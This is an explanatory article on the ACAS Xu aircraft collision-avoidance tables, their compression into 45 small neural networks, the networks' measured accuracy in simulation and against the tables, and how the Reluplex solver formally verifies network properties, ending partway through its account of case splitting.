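# Formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance neural networks

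## What ACAS Xu does and why its tables are so large

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when there is a risk of collision, instructs its own aircraft to turn, climb or descend. Engineers compute these instructions before flight for many millions of possible encounters and store them in tables of several gigabytes. Since 2016 researchers have trained small neural networks to replace an early version of those tables, and these networks have become the standard test for software that proves facts about neural networks.

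*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three protections against mid-air collisions. The first is planning, which has eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is air traffic controllers, or pilots looking out of the window. The last is a collision-avoidance system, which matters mostly in the final minute before a possible impact. Airliners today carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which became compulsory on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. TCAS applies hand-written if-then rules to straight-line projections of each flight path. It issues many needless alerts in dense traffic, and changing one rule can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

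ACAS X is the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS. Its designers assigned a penalty to each bad outcome and used an optimisation procedure to find the best response to each situation. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, selects from the same vertical instructions as TCAS. The versions for unmanned aircraft, including ACAS Xu, have to work with lower climb and descent rates, so they add instructions to turn. Most of the verification research on ACAS Xu concerns these turn instructions.

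### One encounter

Take two aircraft flying straight at each other at the same height. The aircraft that carries the system is the ownship, and the other is the intruder. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe any such meeting with seven variables, here with made-up values for the head-on case:

| Variable | Meaning | Value in the example |
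|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 24,000 ft |
| θ | direction to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | 0° |
| ψ | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading | 180° |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 600 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 600 ft/s |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | clear of conflict |

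The system issues one of five advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means that no turn is necessary. Weak left and weak right are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns of 3.0 degrees per second.

In the example, the gap closes at 1,200 ft/s, which leaves 20 seconds. If the ownship turns at once and the intruder holds its course, a weak turn moves the ownship about 3,100 ft sideways in that time and a strong turn about 5,700 ft. If the ownship waits ten seconds, the same turns move it only about 800 ft and 1,500 ft. Turning early is safer, but a system that always turned early would turn for many aircraft that were never going to come close.

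The variable τ adds height to an otherwise two-dimensional description of the encounter. Suppose the intruder is well above the ownship and will take another 60 seconds to descend to its height. If the two aircraft will pass each other long before then, a turn is unnecessary. The previous advisory is included to keep the advisories consistent. The system issues a new one about once a second, and an aircraft told to turn left and then right loses time on both turns.

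### Working out the scores

The table comes from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. The model consists of states (the possible encounters), actions (the five advisories), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and costs. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Anything about the past that matters must therefore be part of the state, which is why the previous advisory is one of the table's dimensions.

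Dynamic programming solves such a model backwards. In its textbook form, the expected cost Q of taking action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and the minimum picks the cheapest action a′ available there. At the very end of an encounter there is no next state and the cost is known: large if the aircraft came too close, zero if they did not. The computation fills in those entries, then the entries one step earlier, and so on.

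Suppose, using invented numbers, that a near mid-air collision has a cost of 1 and any turn advisory has a cost of 0.02. In some state one step before the end, flying on carries a 10% risk of a near mid-air collision and a strong left turn carries a 1% risk. Flying on then has an expected cost of 0.10 and the turn has one of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the turn is the better advisory. In a less dangerous state, where the risks are 1% and 0.1%, flying on has an expected cost of 0.010 and the turn has one of 0.021, so the best advisory is clear of conflict. The procedure then uses the lower cost in each state, 0.03 and 0.010, to calculate expected costs for the step before. With the right costs, it balances safety, needless alerts and other operational demands as the designers of ACAS X intended.

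The result is a look-up table with one score per advisory for every state on a grid. The lowest score is best in some versions, including the public neural networks, and the highest is best in others. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the measured encounter and compares the five scores there.

Storing only the best advisory would take far less memory, but ACAS Xu keeps all five scores for two reasons. First, its sensors are imperfect, so it represents the encounter as a few weighted possible states and picks the advisory with the best weighted sum of scores across them. Second, Julian and colleagues explain that the scores let a table built for one intruder work for several. The system looks up the scores for each intruder separately, then either adds them or uses the worst case.

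The table works well, but it does not prevent every collision, even in simulation. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), the paper that first replaced the table with a network, reports results from more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each was. With the original table, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.5 in 10,000. The system issued an alert in 55% of encounters and reversed the direction of its advisory in 0.7%. These are not rates per flight, because the encounter set concentrates on near misses. A network that agreed with the table everywhere could still let some encounters end in a near mid-air collision.

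### From ninety million states to gigabytes

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the grid of one set of horizontal tables in full. It has 10 values of τ, 41 of distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds:

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states

There is one such table for each of the five previous advisories. With five scores per state, each table holds about 449 million numbers and takes up 944 MB, or roughly two bytes per number. All five tables together take up 4.7 GB.

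These grids are all coarse. The 39 values for a full circle, for example, are more than nine degrees apart on average. The table is still large because each variable multiplies its size by the number of values on that variable's grid. The two speeds alone account for a factor of 144, and doubling the resolution of all six gridded variables would make the table 64 times larger.

Other papers give different sizes because they describe different tables. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states, counting the previous advisory as part of the state. With five scores per state, it held 600 million scores, which take over 2 GB. Dynamic programming had originally produced hundreds of gigabytes, and the engineers had thinned the grid by a factor of 180 by removing states where the scores changed smoothly from one point to the next.

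A few gigabytes are nothing to a modern computer. The trouble is that certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so manufacturers would like ACAS Xu to run on equipment that regulators have already accepted. Julian and colleagues say that there is no formal limit for such legacy avionics, but that a representation under 120 MB would be small enough. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, offer a more recent yardstick: the latest variants of one flight management computer, from GE Aerospace, have 512 MB of memory. A single one of the 944 MB tables would not fit. The 45 public networks need about 3 MB between them, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), and this saving is the whole case for using a network here. The table already contains the answers. (Boniol and colleagues avoid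 networks altogether and compress the advisories exactly.)

### Five things called ACAS Xu

The literature uses the name loosely, and a result about one of the following does not carry over to the others.

| Name | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised ACAS Xu | the system that the standards DO-386 and ED-275 specify, with tables | published standard |
| Early prototype tables | scores for the five turn advisories, from before the standard | research material |
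| Public networks | 45 small networks trained on an early prototype | research benchmark |
| HCAS and VCAS | simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents | proof of concept |
| ACAS sXu | the family member for small drones | separate standard |

RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, published DO-386, its 1,935-page standard for ACAS Xu, in December 2020. The European counterpart is ED-275. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020) describes the algorithms for tracking traffic and choosing an advisory.

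HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the system in the standard. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s, which removes two dimensions. It splits the rest into 40 parts of 53,792 states each, one for each combination of eight τ values and five previous advisories. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions in DO-386 at comparable grid spacing would require about 1.2 billion states per part.

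The tables that Boniol and colleagues call "certified" may well be closer to the prototype than to the published standard. They have about 9 million states for one value of τ and one previous advisory. The gap between this figure and the estimate above proves little by itself, since a designer may choose a coarser grid. The difference in advisories is stronger evidence. According to a comparison by Christensen and colleagues, DO-386 has the aircraft turn left or right toward a target track angle, and the five weak and strong advisories are only a proxy for this. Katz and colleagues, in contrast, describe the horizontal advisories of the unmanned versions as ranges of turn rate.

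There appear to be no reports of a network version of ACAS Xu being certified or flown. NASA flew ACAS Xu at Edwards Air Force Base in November and December 2014, as documented in Marston's *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests*, but that was two years before the first paper on network compression. That paper acknowledged "significant certification concerns". In April 2026 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, was still finalising its certification standards for systems that detect and avoid traffic, according to Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026). The flights covered in that article used the FAA's ACAS X algorithm. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* describes networks as an option being explored for small drones.

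*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a demonstration of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that is unrelated to the ACAS Xu tables. The network plans the avoidance manoeuvre on a test aircraft. A separate monitor predicts where the plan leads and can switch to a conventional backup planner, so the network's safety depends partly on the monitor.

### Testing, proof and counterexamples

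The ACAS Xu networks are ReLU networks. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function max(0, x) is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Each of the five output units computes the score for one advisory as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

Engineers test a network by running it on chosen inputs. For a table, such tests could in principle cover every state, because the table lists a finite number of them. A network also gives answers between the grid points, and its five inputs, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow up to 2^160 combinations (about 10^48), which is too many to test. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical argument that covers all inputs in a stated range.

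A network with one input and two hidden units can show the difference between testing and verification. Let the units compute max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x), and let the output be their sum. The property to check is that the output stays above 0.1 for every x between 0 and 2. Tests at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 all pass, with outputs of 0.2 or more. A verifier would instead consider two cases. The output is x − 1 for x above 1 and 1 − x for x below 1, and both fall to zero at x = 1. That input is a counterexample, meaning a specific input for which the property fails. For ACAS Xu, a counterexample is a particular encounter, with a distance, angles and speeds, that an engineer can feed to the network and inspect.

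A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. For example, the output of the little network never exceeds 1.5, but a crude method that bounds each hidden unit between 0 and 1 can show only that the sum is at most 2, so it has to return "unknown". Splitting the problem into the two cases proves the 1.5 bound, since the output is at most 1 in each. But the number of cases can double with every further hidden unit, and each public ACAS Xu network has 300 of them.

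## Small neural networks trained to reproduce the tables

A neural network stores only its weights and calculates the five scores for each encounter. If these scores are close enough to those in the look-up table, the aircraft can carry the weights instead of the table.

Simpler substitutes for the tables were too inaccurate or too large. Julian and colleagues fitted a linear function to the 120 million states of their table, but its typical error was 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so guessing the average score every time would have done as well. They also tried decision trees, which sort the states with a series of yes-or-no questions and store an average score at the end of each branch. Trees of up to 100 MB still chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. In 2016, they had tested "origami compression", which folds the table along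 its left-right symmetry and merges parts that are nearly identical. The most accurate version kept the best advisory in 99.66% of states but took up 813 MB. The smallest took up 173 MB, still above the 120 MB that would suit older avionics, and changed the best advisory in almost 12% of states. A network with 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB and changed the best advisory in about 2% of states.

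### Training on the scores

This first network had seven inputs, one for each variable of the encounter, and five outputs, one for each advisory. Julian and colleagues trained it to reproduce the scores in the table, starting with random weights and feeding it the table in shuffled batches of 65,536 states. After each batch, a loss function combined the errors into a single number, and an optimiser moved each weight slightly in the direction that lowered that number. They ran through the whole table 1,200 times, which took four days on four graphics processors.

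The usual loss for such a task is the squared error, e², where e is the network's score minus the table's score. It treats overestimates and underestimates alike. But in many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, and then the direction of a small error decides which advisory wins. Here is an example with invented scores, in which the highest score wins:

| | Weak left | COC | Advisory | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
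|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.50 | 0.45 | weak left | | |
| Network A | 0.60 | 0.35 | weak left | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Network B | 0.40 | 0.55 | COC | 0.02 | 22 |

Both networks are wrong by 0.10 on each score, so they have the same squared error, but network A still advises the turn while network B advises flying on.

The last column comes from an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors heavily if they push the scores toward a different advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write it out for HCAS and VCAS, where the highest score wins:

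- score of the best advisory too low: loss = c(N − 1)(e² + |e|)
- score of any other advisory too high: loss = c(e² + |e|)
- all other errors: loss = e²

N is the number of advisories and c is a constant, set to 40. With five advisories, the multipliers are 160 for the best advisory and 40 for the others. The factor N − 1 compensates for each state having only one best advisory and four others. Network B therefore has a loss of 160 × (0.01 + 0.10) = 17.6 on weak left and 40 × (0.01 + 0.10) = 4.4 on COC, or 22 in total, which is 1,100 times the loss of network A.

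The 2016 loss was similar but lacked the |e| term. That term matters for near-ties because its slope stays constant, whereas the slope of e² shrinks to zero with the error, so training on e² barely corrects small errors. When the scores are costs, as in the public networks, the heavily penalised directions are reversed, so the heavier penalties fall on overestimating the best advisory's cost and underestimating the others'.

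With plain squared error, the 2016 network reproduced each of the four turn advisories in 72–74% of the states where the table gave that advisory. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. A loss designed purely for classification could also have preserved the best advisory, but it would not have trained the network to reproduce the scores, which ACAS Xu needs.

The asymmetric loss only partly preserves the other scores. The best advisory changed in 2.07% of states, but the order of the top two changed in 23.8%, and the order of all five changed in 37.9%. For one intruder at a precisely known position, only the best advisory matters. But when the system adds up scores across several intruders, an advisory that is second-best for each of them can have the best total, so errors in the lower ranks can change which advisory is chosen.

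### Why this is compression

The ACAS Xu table contains the answer for every state on its grid, and training uses all of them. The 2.07% error rate is therefore a complete count, equal to about 2.5 million of the 120 million states, rather than an estimate for unseen data. Most machine learning uses only a sample. The developers of a tumour-detection network, for example, might have a few thousand labelled scans, and they set some aside to estimate its error rate on scans that no one has labelled.

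The main difficulty is limited capacity. There are 600 million scores and 600,000 parameters, or a thousand scores per parameter, so the network has to find regularities in the table, and it makes errors where it cannot represent the details. By contrast, a network trained on a small sample may memorise it and then fail on new cases.

The table stores answers only at grid points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who released the public networks with their 2017 paper *Reluplex*, argue there that networks need verification because they learn from a finite set of inputs and must then behave correctly on others. For ACAS Xu, those other inputs are the states between grid points. Anyone who has the table can find a network's errors on the grid by checking every state there.

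### Forty-five networks instead of one

The single network was small but slow, taking 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation on a modern computer, about 50 times as long as a table look-up. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders at once, consider several possible positions for each and look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last. This can require hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories, on avionics much slower than a modern computer. Julian and colleagues tried deleting the weakest connections, but removing 60% of them doubled the error rate, and the gain in speed would have been too small.

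They then split the table by previous advisory and by τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each part. There are 45 public networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds). Since τ and the previous advisory determine which network to use, each network needs only the other five variables as inputs.

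In the head-on encounter from the previous section, τ is 0 and the previous advisory is clear of conflict, so the first network applies. Its inputs are the distance (24,000 ft), the two angles (0 and π radians), and the two speeds (both 600 ft/s), all rescaled.

Each public network has six hidden layers of 50 units. Every unit has one weight for each value it receives, plus one constant:

| Connection | Weights | Constants | Total |
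|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs to the first hidden layer | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| five connections between hidden layers | 12,500 | 250 | 12,750 |
| last hidden layer to 5 outputs | 250 | 5 | 255 |
| Whole network | 13,000 | 305 | 13,305 |

At four bytes per number, one network takes up about 53 KB. The 45 networks together contain 598,725 numbers and take up 2.4 MB, almost exactly as much as the single large network. But the system evaluates only one small network for each state, which takes about a forty-fifth of the arithmetic the large network would need.

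Katz and colleagues describe these networks as having 8 layers in one place and 6 hidden layers in another. Both are correct, since the 8 includes the input and output layers.

The 45 networks that Julian and colleagues tested in simulation are slightly smaller than the public networks, with 45 units per hidden layer and about 11,000 parameters each. The two sets are closely related, but the simulation results may not apply to the public networks.

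### Performance in simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues compared the table with the networks by simulating three-dimensional encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. The intruder followed its own flight path, and the ownship followed the advisories of either the table or a network. The first comparison used 1.5 million encounters. The second used 10 million, after the engineers had changed the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system announces "clear of conflict" between two turn advisories while the threat remains.

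| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1.5 million encounters* | | | | |
| Original table | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | |
| Single large network | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | |
| *10 million encounters* | | | | |
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
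| 45 networks, COC penalty removed from training | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.5% |
| 45 networks, also trained with online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.0% |

The single network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth scores, which avoid the jumps that come from using the nearest grid point. In one simulated encounter from the 2018 paper, a network alerted seven seconds before the table did and prevented a near mid-air collision. The 2016 paper cautions that earlier alerts often mean more unnecessary ones, and that an encounter set made up mostly of near misses is poorly suited to counting them.

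The first version of the 45 networks performed worse than the table, with 25% more near mid-air collisions. One cause was a penalty in the table that starts abruptly. If the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on straight paths, the table adds this penalty to the "clear of conflict" advisory so that the system does not end an alert too early. A ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so it fits the jump at the edge of that region badly, and fitting it also worsens the scores elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it to the network's output in flight, which is easy because a short formula gives the closest distance.

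The other cause was the asymmetric loss. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight with "online costs". After a strong turn, for example, these make the clear-of-conflict and weak-turn advisories less attractive, again to avoid ending an alert too early. The asymmetric loss rewards a network for overstating the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, so the adjustments were often too small to change which advisory was chosen. The remedy was to add the online costs to the table before identifying the best advisory for the loss.

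With both changes, the networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, 1.451 per 10,000 encounters against 1.472. If all encounters counted equally, that would be about 1,451 against 1,472 in 10 million, and chance alone would typically move each count by about 38. Both systems ran on the same encounters, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the result is still best treated as a tie. The networks reversed their advisories slightly more often than the table, split them less often and ran 3% faster.

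In the final version, conventional code adds the penalty and the online costs to the network's raw scores before the aircraft receives an advisory. A property proved for the raw scores therefore may not hold for that advisory.

### The 2026 comparison with the tables

Boniol and colleagues measured how many states get different advisories from the network and the table, whereas simulated encounters show only how often the aircraft come too close. They ran five of the public networks, the first one for each previous advisory, on the table's states. They compared each network's advisories with the table's, separately for states where the table gives clear of conflict and states where it requires a turn.

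| Network | Agreement on clear-of-conflict states | Agreement on turn states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The columns differ partly because the clear-of-conflict states form large uniform regions, while the turn states form narrower regions divided among four advisories. An overall average can be high even when agreement on the turns is poor. If 95% of states were clear of conflict, for example, a network with 98% agreement there and only 60% on the turns would still agree with the table in 96% of states overall. The averages that Julian and Kochenderfer report for their simplified systems, 97.9% for HCAS and 94.9% for VCAS, therefore do not measure how well those networks do on turns or climbs specifically.

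In 2016, the single network reproduced 90–94% of each turn advisory. The public networks' turn figures are much lower, which is harder to explain. They are lower than even those of the 2016 network trained with plain squared error.

The tables are probably a large part of the answer, because Boniol and colleagues appear to have used different ones from those behind the public networks. Julian and Kochenderfer say that the public networks came from an early version of the ACAS Xu table. Katz and colleagues give its size as over 2 GB, which matches the table with 120 million states, or about 2.7 million for each of the 45 networks. The tables from 2026 have 449 million states, about 9 million for each combination of τ and previous advisory. If the public networks came from the 120-million-state table, at least 70% of the states in each of these larger parts were not in the training data, and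 the networks had to predict their scores rather than reproduce them. If the designers also changed the costs between versions, the networks were trained on a different system's scores.

The networks may also have real weaknesses. The first version of the 45 networks in the 2018 paper issued alerts in 57% of encounters, compared with 67% for its table. This would happen if the networks too often gave clear of conflict where a turn was due, which would also produce high agreement on clear-of-conflict states and low agreement on turns. The public networks date from early 2017, before Julian and colleagues published their two changes to the training. Katz and colleagues also found an input at which one public network contradicts its own table. The discrepancy had already shown up in simulation, and they planned to fix it by retraining.

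A missing penalty is a less convincing explanation. The public networks would miss some turns if they were trained without the penalty on clear of conflict and the 2026 comparison did not add it back. But the penalty applies only after a turn advisory, so its absence would not affect the first network, which presumably covers the case where the previous advisory was clear of conflict. That network has the lowest agreement.

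The 57–70% range therefore shows that these five networks are poor substitutes for the 2026 tables, but it does not measure how much accuracy the compression lost. Measuring that loss would require comparing the public networks with the prototype table they were trained on. Counting each kind of disagreement separately would also help, since advising a weak right turn instead of a strong one is usually a much smaller error than advising no turn.

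## How Reluplex decides whether a property holds

Counting disagreements with the table covers only the grid points. Reluplex, the solver from Katz and colleagues, searches a whole region of inputs for a counterexample. The search is exhaustive, so if it finds no counterexample, the property is proved for the whole region.

### The query

A query consists of the network, a set of limits on its inputs, and the opposite of the desired output. In one example from Katz and colleagues, the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, and the network should not advise clear of conflict. The limits on the inputs are:

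- distance ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 ft
- direction θ between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees to either side
- intruder heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite to the ownship's
- ownship speed of at least 980 ft/s and intruder speed of at least 960 ft/s

The public networks select the advisory with the lowest score, so the negation of the desired output is that the score for clear of conflict is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. This gives four inequalities, one for each turn advisory.

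The solver then looks for an input that meets all these conditions. If there is one, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the input is a counterexample, an encounter in which the network wrongly advises clear of conflict. If there is none, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds for every encounter within the limits. A tie between two scores counts as a violation here, which is the cautious choice.

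Some properties take more than one query. The property "the network advises strong right" fails if any of the other four advisories has a lower score, so its negation has four cases. The solver can check each case separately, and the property holds if all four queries are unsatisfiable.

Every condition must be linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the variables with a constant. Limits on distance, angle and speed fit this form, as do comparisons between two scores. The condition "the aircraft will pass within 500 ft of each other" does not, because the closest distance is not a weighted sum of the inputs. Engineers have to approximate such a condition with ranges of the five inputs.

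### One switch per hidden unit

The network itself also has to become a set of conditions. Almost all of it is already linear. Let *b* be a hidden unit's weighted sum, including the constant, and let *f* = max(0, *b*) be its output. There are two possibilities:

- the unit is on: *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*
- the unit is off: *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0

Both cases are linear, but the input determines which one applies. A public network therefore becomes 305 linear equations, one for each hidden unit and each output, plus 300 of these either/or choices.

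With every unit set to on or off, only linear conditions would remain. Linear programming can find a solution to those or show that none exists, and computers routinely solve such problems with thousands of variables. The obvious method, solving one linear program for every combination of settings, would take too long. With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, and checking a billion per second would take more than 10^73 years.

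But most combinations never occur. In the two-unit network from the first section, one unit is on when x is above 1 and the other when x is below 1, so no input turns both on. A practical solver has to rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one.

General-purpose solvers can do some of this. One common encoding gives each unit a 0-or-1 variable that acts as its on/off switch. Katz and colleagues tried this encoding with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simple queries about the public networks. Gurobi answered three within a second or so and ran out of time after four hours on the rest, while Reluplex answered all eight. Gurobi's logs show that the queries it timed out on were the ones where it could not avoid branching on the switches.

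### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

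The proof turns a well-known NP-complete logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a neural network. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three statements, at least one of which must be true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example that amounts to the following, with the variables renamed:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

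Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" becomes 1 − A. For a clause with the three values p, q and r, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

If all three values are 0, the result is 0. If one or more are 1, the result is 1, because the ReLU cuts off any surplus. The network then adds up the results for all three clauses. Its output is 3 only if every clause is true, for instance when B and C are 1 and A and D are 0. A verifier that determines whether the output can reach 3 therefore also determines whether the puzzle has a solution. The construction works for puzzles of any size, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

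The proof has to handle fractions, because a network accepts them as inputs. If A and B are both 0.5 and C is 0, the first clause equals 1 although none of its statements is true. The 2017 proof included extra hidden units meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these units exclude no inputs, so 0.5 is still allowed. Their replacement uses two units to compute the distance between the input and 0.5 and requires this distance to be exactly 0.5, which is true only for 0 and 1.

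Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that its numbers could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off settings, which take 300 bits for a public network. Given these settings, solving a single linear program confirms the answer.

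Neither flaw undermines the result, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it by showing that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but only because the number of linear programs is then a constant. That constant is 1,024 for ten ReLUs and 2^300 for 300.

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, though. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no method can be fast on every network, but a particular network trained on a particular table may still be quick to verify. Solvers for logic puzzles face the same theoretical limit and still handle many large practical problems, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex in the hope that trained networks would be similar.

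### The simplex method

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The simplex method keeps track of three things:

- **The tableau**, a list of equations. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of variables that are non-basic.
- **The bounds**, a lower and an upper limit for each variable, either of which may be infinite.
- **The assignment**, a current value for each variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds.

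The algorithm starts with every variable at zero and repairs one violated bound at a time. If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, an *update* moves it to an allowed value and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the algorithm cannot move it directly. It first does a *pivot*, which solves the variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables in it, so that the two swap roles. Then it updates the variable. Each repair can push other variables out of bounds, which the algorithm repairs next.

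The search ends with a solution if all variables are within their bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction that would bring it closer to its bounds, no solution exists. For example, suppose s = p + q, p and q can be at most 1, and s must be at least 3. Once p and q both reach 1, s is 2 and cannot rise further, so the conditions contradict each other.

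### Letting the pairs disagree

The simplex method cannot express *f* = max(0, *b*), so Reluplex treats *b* and *f* as separate variables and records which ones belong together. During the search, a pair may temporarily be inconsistent (for example, *b* = 0 and *f* = 0.5), just as a variable in the simplex method may temporarily be out of bounds.

When all variables are within their bounds, Reluplex looks for a broken pair and repairs it. It can change *b* to match *f*, or change *f* to max(0, *b*). The variable it changes must be non-basic, so Reluplex may need to pivot first. If the repair violates any bounds, the ordinary simplex steps fix those violations. The search succeeds once every variable is within its bounds and every pair is consistent.

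Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The weights in their diagram are 1 and −1 into the hidden units and 1 and 1 out of them, and all constants are zero:

- b₁ = x and f₁ = max(0, b₁)
- b₂ = −x and f₂ = max(0, b₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂

The network computes the absolute value of x. According to the paper, its output always equals its input, but this is true only if x is not negative. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. One can read this as a test of the property "y stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1", which is false.

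Reluplex writes each equation with an extra variable that has to equal zero:

- a₁ = −x + b₁
- a₂ = x + b₂
- a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y

These three extra variables are the basic ones at the start. Their lower and upper bounds are both 0, f₁ and f₂ cannot be negative, and b₁ and b₂ have no bounds. The table gives the value of each variable after each step.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
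|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Swap a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Repair the first pair | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Swap a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Swap a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

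**Step 1.** At the start, y is 0 but must be at least 0.5. Because y is non-basic, the solver raises it directly to 0.5, which also raises a₃ to 0.5.

**Step 2.** Now a₃ is too large, and it is basic, so the solver rewrites its equation as f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃, which makes a₃ non-basic. It then sets a₃ back to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5.

**Step 3.** All variables are now within their bounds, so the ordinary simplex method would stop. But the first pair is broken, because f₁ is 0.5 while max(0, b₁) is 0. The solver raises b₁ to 0.5, and a₁ rises with it.

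**Step 4.** To bring a₁ back to 0, the solver rewrites a₁'s equation as x = b₁ − a₁ and substitutes this into the second equation, which becomes a₂ = b₁ + b₂ − a₁. Setting a₁ to 0 raises both x and a₂ to 0.5.

**Step 5.** The solver rewrites the second equation as b₂ = −b₁ + a₁ + a₂ and resets a₂, which lowers b₂ to −0.5. The second pair is still consistent, because max(0, −0.5) is 0.

Every condition now holds, so the query is satisfiable. The counterexample is x = 0.5, for which the network outputs 0.5. In this solution the first unit is on and the second is off. The solver found it through repairs alone, without having to try any unit as on and then as off.

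### Splitting only when repairs fail

Step 2 involved a lucky choice. The equation for a₃ also contains f₂, so the solver could have raised f₂ to 0.5 instead. Repairing the second pair would then have set b₂ to 0.5, which requires x to be −0.5, outside its bounds. Bringing x back to 0 would have returned b₂ to 0 and broken the pair again. A solver that kept making the same choices could repeat this cycle forever.

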